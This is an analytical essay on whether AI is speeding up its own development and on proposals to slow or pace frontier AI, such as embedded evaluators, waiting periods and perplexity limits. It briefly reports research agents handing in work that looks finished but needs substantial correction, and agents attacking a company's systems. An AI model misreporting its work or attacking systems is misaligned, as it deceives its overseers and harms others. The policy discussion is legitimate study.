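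METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the 80% guess is right, AI alone would have made Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast as before. People were still in charge of the research. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

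The estimate depends heavily on METR's method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. Its data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to tests than its competitors do.

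METR also cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

The result also relies on models the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models that finished training between July and October. Zvi writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Outsiders who saw steady progress and insiders who saw acceleration could therefore both have read their data correctly.

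Few people can check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said the details could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. Kahn (2026) adds in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that METR could not examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The public must largely trust METR's judgement, although METR is still a more credible source than Anthropic because it is an outside group with no shares to sell.

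### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees report far larger effects than METR measured. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of the newest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought.

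METR had already made a similar criticism in its review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It objected to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge such questions.

Both figures could be right. Under Amdahl's law, making some tasks twelve times faster doubles the overall pace if those tasks originally took about 55% of the time.

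Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Thomas Kwa of METR concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa 2026). His calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when an agent can produce lines with almost no effort. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

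Anthropic's other measure is the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company put it at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but used its own models for the ratings. According to Zvi, Benjamin Todd extended that trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Six months of self-rated data are a poor basis for such a forecast, and the remaining tasks are likely to be harder.

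Even so, the figures matter for Anthropic's own rules. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed if progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic said only that it might cross the threshold "imminently".

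In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR also said the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

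### From one fast year to a runaway loop

If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, Cotra writes. The feedback model shows how sensitive such forecasts are.

Let *s* be today's speed as a multiple of the old one, and suppose that the past year's better software caused the whole increase. If *g* was the old yearly growth rate, the logarithm of *A* rose by *s* · *g* over the year while growth became *s* times as fast. That gives *k* = ln *s* / (*s* · *g*). In the model, the time left before *A* becomes infinite is 1 divided by *k* times the current growth rate, and everything except *s* cancels:

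time left = 1 / ln *s* years

| Speed compared with before | Where the figure comes from | Time left in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 10.5 years |
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's judgement | 3.8 years |
| 1.4 | All developers included | 3.0 years |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 1.6 years |
| 3 | High end of METR's judgement | 11 months |

A government that wanted to slow AI before a runaway would have more than a decade to act in the first row's scenario and less than a year in the last row's. METR's analysis is consistent with both.

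These dates are not forecasts, because METR fitted a single new speed to the year since October 2025, while a feedback loop requires the speed to keep rising as models improve. A one-off gain from giving every researcher a good coding agent would produce the same 1.9 figure, with no further acceleration. The calculation also attributes the whole increase to AI, although METR does not, and leaves out the limits on experiments.

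METR saw no strong sign that algorithms, computing or data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as more information came in, and it said it was not confident. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version, so outsiders can test this part of the case for a loop less than any other.

### OpenAI's agents do much more, its models improve slightly faster

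In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI also warned that overall progress would probably not increase as much as its figures for code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

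That month the writer Ramez Naam argued against the idea of runaway AI progress in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). On his reading, OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. OpenAI's later figures rose, though they may not cover the same kind of work. A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

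OpenAI cautioned that part of the gain may come from what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If people learn to give agents only the jobs that agents do well, the success rate rises even if the model is no better. The rate could also fall as models improve, if people start to trust them with harder work.

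Success varied widely between types of work:

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Under Amdahl's law, the tasks that AI speeds up least would limit how fast a fully automated laboratory could work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents sometimes hand in work that looks finished but needs substantial correction.

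Kahn describes an inference that people drew from the Riemann proof, that an AI that can prove the hypothesis can probably also make large improvements in how people design and train AI. But in the months before the proof, OpenAI's agents failed at three quarters of the tasks that involved code for running models. The comparison is loose because Alpöge used a model from a different company, but strength in mathematics does not guarantee strength in every part of AI research.

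By October each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. OpenAI's best models gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch index after August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT. That is 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points a year.

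Agent work rose elevenfold while the pace of progress differed by 17%, which suggests that progress increases much less than proportionally with agent time. This comparison may slightly understate the agents' effect, because a model takes months to build and work done in October may not show up in scores until 2027.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. The first answer implies that staff think 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, a gain of about two thirds per person. That is large, but far below the twelvefold gains that Anthropic's employees report, and the trade was hypothetical.

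Who came up with the ideas may matter more than who wrote the code. Researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, the first and largest stage of its training, credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training stages and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas. A few anecdotes from one team can't establish a trend, but they are an early sign of the kind of help from AI that a self-sustaining loop would need.

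### Falling gains on an old test

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis rejects the idea that AI progress is speeding itself up, arguing in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that returns on AI research are diminishing. By his figures, yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

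When a test has a maximum score of 100%, gains must shrink as models approach that maximum. Suppose that a model starts with even odds of answering a question correctly and that each year's progress triples those odds. Its score rises from 50% to 75%, 90% and 96.4%, so the gains are 25, 15 and 6.4 points even though progress is constant. If progress accelerates, so that the odds triple in the first year, quadruple in the second and quintuple in the third, the gains are 25, 17 and 6 points. Gains shrink in both cases, so shrinking gains alone cannot show that progress is slowing.

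Zvi expects scores on most fixed tests to follow an S-shaped curve, because the questions on each test are usually too similar in difficulty. New tests avoid this problem for a while, as FrontierMath did when MMLU scores had almost no room left to rise.

El Louadi's other chart compares a smooth line of "observed" progress with the sudden leap that an explosion would produce. But he calculated that line by putting smooth growth in training compute into a smooth formula for expected performance, so it would be smooth however the models actually performed.

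His point about cost is stronger. If companies must spend ever more for each gain, ideas are getting harder to find, which lowers *k*. But rising spending alone does not show that *k* is negative, because a company may also spend more when research pays better. El Louadi also wrote in November 2025 that human researchers had originated every major architectural advance since 2023. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra makes the boundary between human and AI contributions less clear, although most of the ideas its staff named still came from humans.

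### What AI researchers expect

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Some of the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*.

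The mid-2028 date does not depend on runaway acceleration. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, or five doublings from the 16 hours that METR measured in the spring of 2026. Models would reach 500 hours in late 2027 at one doubling every four months, and in early 2029 at the older rate of one every seven months. Mid-2028 lies between the two. But models would succeed at tasks of that length only half the time, and a company would want better odds before giving them a three-month project.

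Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but the researchers disagreed about how hard it would be to achieve. Staff at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas.

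Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another fail. Some academics feared that colleagues would think them cranks for discussing an intelligence explosion, so concern for their careers may partly explain their silence. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress and attract people who already believe in one. These are reasons to discount both groups' views a little, but they don't settle the technical disagreement.

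Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and the 25 who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews predate the AI agents of 2026, so some of the academics may have changed their minds since.

Many interviewees named evidence that would change their minds, and in eight transcripts they cited coding ability. One professor gave the example of an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. The Lean proof that Alpöge produced with Claude is more than a thousand times that length, but it had a proof checker to catch every mistake, and most software doesn't have an equivalent check.

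A company researcher suggested watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, which he thought was perhaps five doublings away. If each doubling took four months, AI would reach that horizon in the spring of 2027. METR would need longer tasks to detect it.

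## Who would have the tools under a slowdown and without one

Much of the evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from models that the public cannot use. This weakens the argument that a slowdown would keep powerful tools from most people, because companies already hold some of those tools back. Access to AI for everyday uses, though, was very wide by December 2026.

### Users and prices

OpenAI says that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and more than 100 million pay for it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). That is about one person in seven worldwide, and twelve times as many as in November 2023. The number of paying users rose by about 70% in about ten months, counting business users at both dates. ПРАЙМ's *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026) reports that it doubled, but the February figure of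 50 million left out 9 million business users, while the December figure includes them.

The price of a given level of ability has fallen too. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work at less than a third of the cost. Companies charge developers by the token, a short piece of text, and OpenAI cut that price by only 20%, so the new model must also have used less than about 42% of the tokens that GPT-6 Astra used on the test.

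In June OpenAI described a mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, two months after GPT-5.5 came out. These are a company's own comparisons, so they are better evidence that prices are falling than of how fast. An outside source, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, reports that DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from China, rivalled OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at a thirtieth of the cost.

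Prices can also rise. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on an index that combines many tests, at 60% of the cost per task, but only at an introductory price. Google planned to double that price after 30 November, which would make Argon about 20% more expensive than GPT-6 Astra for the same work.

Heavy use of the strongest models remains expensive. thezvi quotes estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 monthly Claude plan covers $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 at developer prices, but only $2,460 worth of Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model at the time. About eleven in twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing, so the number of users is a poor measure of how many people have the best tools.

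### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models give people fuller access than a subscription does. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. The frontier advances about 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap equals nearly seven months of progress, and four months may be an underestimate.

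Later estimates depend on the skill tested. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

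The lag could soon grow. Since September the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American companies have tightened their defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall nine months behind.

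Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. A comparison on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two relative to private tests. But testers often run open models through outside providers, which may serve weakened versions and so exaggerate the gap on private tests.

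For many tasks, a lag of months hardly matters. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind most of Anthropic's growth. People who want to run a model on their own computer wait longer, because the best open-weight models need more hardware than most people own. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

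The same lag gives defenders time to prepare. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. If a closed model gains such an ability first, software makers have a few months to speed up their release of fixes before anyone can download a model that can do the same. A shorter lag therefore improves access but leaves defenders less time.

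### What companies hold back without a slowdown

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners, whose participation OpenAI disclosed to officials. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become the long-term default.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, that paying customers were to follow within days, and that only a small group of trusted testers had the strongest cybersecurity functions. The public version could review code for weaknesses but would not write programs to exploit them, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

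GPT-6.2 Astra widened the gap between what a model can do and what its customers may do with it. In an internal test on recent browser flaws, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default limits in response, and admits the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

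Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to governments and trusted partners, and forbade them to share or resell their access. Two weeks later it opened the model to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. Free users still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

These waits were short for anyone who could pay $20 a month. But the model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts was still not public in late November, nearly twelve weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Cost does not seem to be the reason, since OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

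Sometimes the public does not get the output either. In October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. There is good reason to check first, but outside mathematicians can neither run the model nor read the proof.

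### Four policies after one year

A rough calculation can show who would have which models under different rules. Suppose that companies' best internal models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, as released models have. Each company uses a new model for three months before selling access to it, and open-weight models trail the released ones by another four months. If today's best internal model is set at 0, the best model on sale is at −3.5 and the best open-weight model is at about −8.2.

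Under the first policy, developers release models as freely as before but train at half speed, so the yearly gain is 7 points. Under the second, training continues at full speed, but companies must wait nine months instead of three before releasing a model, and open-weight developers still trail by four months. The third policy only bans new open-weight releases. Apart from Epoch's figures, the numbers are invented.

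| Policy | The public | Leading companies | Governments | Assumption that decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower training, open release | On sale: +5.3; open-weight: +2.9 | +7 | Up to +7, if inspectors can use the models they check | Developers everywhere slow down, and companies do not delay releases |
| Limits on release only | On sale: +3.5; open-weight: −1.2 | +14 | Up to +14, if officials test models during the wait | Companies may use their own models while the public waits |
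| Limits on open-weight models | On sale: +10.5; open-weight: −8.2, from existing copies | +14 | Up to +14, if companies share early versions | Companies keep selling nearly their best models to everyone |
| No limits | On sale: +10.5; open-weight: +5.8 | +14 | Up to +14, if companies share early versions | Companies keep releasing models within about three months |

Slower training would leave the public with weaker tools than no limits would, as opponents of a slowdown argue. But it would also reduce the companies' lead over their customers to about 1.8 points, half the lead with no limits and a sixth of the lead under the release limit. In the first year, the public would have better models under slower training than under the release limit. After fifteen months the reverse would be true, because the release limit delays models by a fixed nine months, while the loss from slower training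 keeps growing.

The column for governments is the most uncertain. Google's first partners for Argon included governments, and British and American testers have examined several frontier models, but a government without such an arrangement has access only to what the public has. A release limit could therefore favour a few governments over the rest, as well as companies over their customers.

If a slowdown bound only the leading companies and open-weight developers kept gaining 14 points a year, open-weight models would reach +5.8, ahead of every model on sale and close behind the companies' internal models. Access would be excellent, but the frontier as a whole would have slowed much less than the slowdown's supporters wanted. This is less likely if open-weight developers depend on distilling the leading models, because their progress would then slow as well. Several leading Chinese laboratories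 deny that they depend on distillation.

A ban on open-weight models has the same weakness if only one country adopts it. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, about six months after the closed version, but three Chinese models beat it on a coding test, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*. An American ban would remove Meta's model, but people elsewhere could still download the stronger Chinese ones. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

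That article also gives an example of a tool defenders might lose. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A critic quoted in the article replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

The case for having no limits depends on how fast AI improves. If companies' internal models began to gain 28 points a year, as they might if AI sped up its own development, the same three-month wait would put customers 7 points behind instead of 3.5. The public's tools would also be improving faster than ever, which might please someone who cares about what people can do with AI. But anyone concerned about the balance of power should worry that the gap in ability had doubled.

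### Do most people need better models yet?

Supporters of slower training can reply that most people and firms use far less than existing models can do. Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago and a former head of India's central bank, makes this case in his November column in Mint. AI may have solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, he writes, but his bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a transfer before he angrily demands a human. He asks why companies devote so much computing power to models whose abilities only a few can fully use.

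Suppose that a firm's benefit from AI is the ability of its model multiplied by the share of that ability it has learned to use. The firm uses 20%, and better models normally increase ability by 10% a year. If slower training cuts that growth to 5%, the firm is 4.5% worse off after a year than it would have been. If it learns to use 25% of the model's ability instead of 20%, it is 25% better off. The slow adoption figures suggest that many firms are in this position, and they would gain far more from training their staff than from new models.

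Users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra fit Rajan's view. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, on thezvi, reports that most feedback was negative because the model, though it solves extremely hard problems, often misjudges what the user wants. The writer kept using the older Claude Opus 5.5 for the most part. Sam Altman accepted that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models nice to work with. A limit on training for raw ability would not obviously stop that work, although a badly written one might.

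OpenAI's brief slowdown in the autumn is also a small real example. The company scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in late September and briefly paused training of its most capable systems, then released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers kept GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Two months is too short to show what they would lose from a delay of several years.

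The reply is weak where it claims that a slowdown gives people time to catch up. Firms can learn to use today's models while AI companies train the next ones, so slower training helps only if it makes firms learn faster. It might do so if managers now put off reorganising because they expect a better model within months, or if they have to redo their work each time one arrives. But a more reliable model can also be easier to adopt, so Rajan's bank might get its chatbot sooner from a stronger model than from more practice with a weak one.

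Rajan wants to slow the construction of data centres, which he expects to raise the price of using AI and so make employers more reluctant to replace staff. This may protect jobs, but it would make AI more expensive for users than slower training alone would. A limit on training could lower the price, because companies could use the chips they no longer needed for training to serve customers.

### Gains that need a stronger model

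Opponents of a slowdown can answer that its effect on a few researchers matters more than its effect on the typical user. Most people will never design a drug, but they benefit when researchers do. If a laboratory needs a stronger model to find a new medicine, patients would benefit from that model even if their banks had not yet learned to use the old one. The most important gains may therefore come from models that nobody has built yet.

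In mathematics, a new model suddenly produced results that people had wanted for decades. The evidence in medicine is weaker. Business Today's *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Argon globally* reports Google's claims that Argon can help diagnose rare diseases and design enzymes. But these are a company's claims about an existing model, and they do not show that the next treatments need a stronger one, or how much stronger it would have to be.

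Suppose a treatment needs a model 14 points better than today's best. Companies would have that model in a year at full speed and in two years at half speed. The treatment would need the same clinical trials either way, so at half speed patients would get it a year later. If it needed a model 42 points better, they would get it three years later. Slower training would therefore delay the most distant benefits longest, and those are also the least certain.

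Some of the gains may need only models that companies have already built but not released. OpenAI's mathematical model is the obvious candidate, since scientists outside the company cannot try it on their own problems. Giving them access could bring results sooner than training its successor, although OpenAI may have safety reasons for waiting.

A release limit could also make an exception for research. Google is offering 10,000 scientists six months of free access to the highest tier of its AI development platform, and a regulator could let a similar group use new models before the public could. This would preserve much of the medical benefit, but somebody would have to choose the scientists, and an amateur or a small company with a good idea might be left out.

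## Whether a slowdown could be measured, agreed and kept

A limit on training works only if developers obey it, including those in countries that never wanted one. Critics of a pause expect some developers to disobey. They also argue that even a pause everyone obeyed could make AI more dangerous once it ended.

### How a pause could backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made an early statement of this case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), an essay written when GPT-4 was the strongest model. She asked readers to judge the pause that governments would really adopt, not an ideal one. She thought a binding worldwide treaty very unlikely, because any country could gain wealth and military power by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret. If only some Western countries paused, she expected the researchers who cared least about safety to work remotely for laboratories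 abroad, and other governments to invest more so they could overtake the West.

A country that stopped alone would gain little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic says American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article mocking his proposals. Once Chinese companies had caught up, the strongest models could come from companies that had never accepted any American safety rule.

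Belrose also warned of a compute overhang, the unused computing capacity that builds up during a pause. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would grow 16-fold in a decade. If governments lifted the pause all at once, companies could use the whole gain immediately. Belrose feared such jumps because engineers use slightly weaker systems they have already tested to help make a new one safe.

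Over two years, better chips alone would increase computing power by a factor of only about 1.7. If the number of chips also doubled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the total increase would be about sevenfold. But companies barred from training larger models would have less reason to buy chips for training. The jump after a pause might only bring AI to about where it would have been without one, but it would still be sudden, which is what worried Belrose.

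Better algorithms weaken any limit on hardware. Suppose a law caps the computing used in each training run, and every year researchers find ways to get the same result with a third as much. After three years, a run within the cap could match one that needs 27 times the cap today. Belrose expected companies to look for loopholes of this kind, such as building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently.

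Her last objection is that a world authority strong enough to enforce a pause would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, even if the pause worked. Enforcement would also get harder as hardware became cheaper and smaller, so inspectors who began with a few large data centres might later want access to ordinary offices. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint in November 2026. According to Freedom Bunker, he objected that Amodei wrote pages on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who could switch it off.

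Research pauses sometimes end. Biologists who stopped certain genetic engineering experiments in 1974 resumed most of them under safety rules the next year. But their pause was voluntary, and no enforcement agency had a reason to prolong it.

Some of Belrose's case is weaker now. She thought that progress would be gradual unless a pause disrupted it, but METR's findings at Anthropic make that less certain. She also argued that a pause would leave safety researchers with only weak models to study. Amodei (2026) agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was true in 2023, and compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, so researchers would have far more to learn during a halt now.

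### Amodei's three steps and his proposed law

In his September essay, Amodei first proposes a step that a company can take alone. Outside evaluators, such as METR, would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, check its safety practices and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The evaluators could publish their findings independently, within confidentiality and security limits, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Anthropic committed to this step, and OpenAI followed.

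The evaluators have less access than Amodei promised. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given them the full access an employee would have, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. The evaluators' independence is also open to question. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Banks also pay fees to some of their regulators, but a bank can't simply dismiss its regulator.

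Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains how a checkpoint might work. If a model could exploit software weaknesses at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that it had specified safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. Companies might also agree to limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.

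Such an agreement could be illegal in the United States. When competitors agree to restrict output, courts may find the deal illegal under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, without considering its benefits. A court would be more lenient with companies that shared safety research but set their own timetables. Amodei therefore wants the government to mediate or to waive some antitrust rules. The American Conservative objects that this would create a cartel, because established companies can afford expensive regulation and newcomers cannot. This criticism is fair for rules that apply to everyone, but weaker for checkpoints that only the strongest models reach, since a start-up without such a model would not need certification.

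The last step is an agreement with China and other authoritarian governments, and it would have to guard against secret cheating. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk from AI, if companies used the time for safety work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a US law instead. It would require companies to assess risks, accept embedded evaluators and undergo outside tests. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if safeguards had not kept up.

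The law would also impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. Anthropic already makes its own frontier models wait 14 days, with an exception for safety research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The wait has a larger effect when self-improvement is faster. If each generation of models takes six months to build and helps build the next, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to nine months and cuts the pace of development by a third. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would stretch the cycle to four months and cut the pace by three quarters.

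A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four such generations a year. Anthropic's present 14-day wait would allow up to 26, so it would do little until generations took only weeks. A waiting period also doesn't limit how much each generation improves, and older models could continue to do research during the wait.

### Pachocki's limit and what perplexity measures

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

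Suppose a model reads a three-word text and, before seeing each word, gives the correct one a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/64, the same as a probability of 1/4 for every word. The model's perplexity is therefore 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, which for *n* pieces of text with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is

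log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Pachocki's figures come from a test on OpenAI's own computer code. The last two columns below assume that he used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to settle open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
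| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to promise not to cross a chosen limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He fears that AI could bring a rush of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics, and that safety research would not keep up. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

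A limit on perplexity would have one large advantage over a cap on computing, because it would also apply to companies that lower their models' perplexity by improving algorithms rather than adding chips. However, perplexity is not a reliable measure of how dangerous a model is.

One reason is that perplexity is an average. A text might have 100 pieces, 99 of them routine and one that requires a difficult idea. If a model's probability for each routine piece rises from 50% to 51%, log-perplexity falls by about 0.02. It falls by about the same amount if, instead, the probability for the difficult piece rises from 1% to 7%. The score therefore doesn't show whether the model has made progress on the difficult idea.

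Perplexity also doesn't measure the improvements companies make after pretraining. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. In between, OpenAI had taught its models to reason step by step. A limit just below GPT-4's value would have allowed all those improvements.

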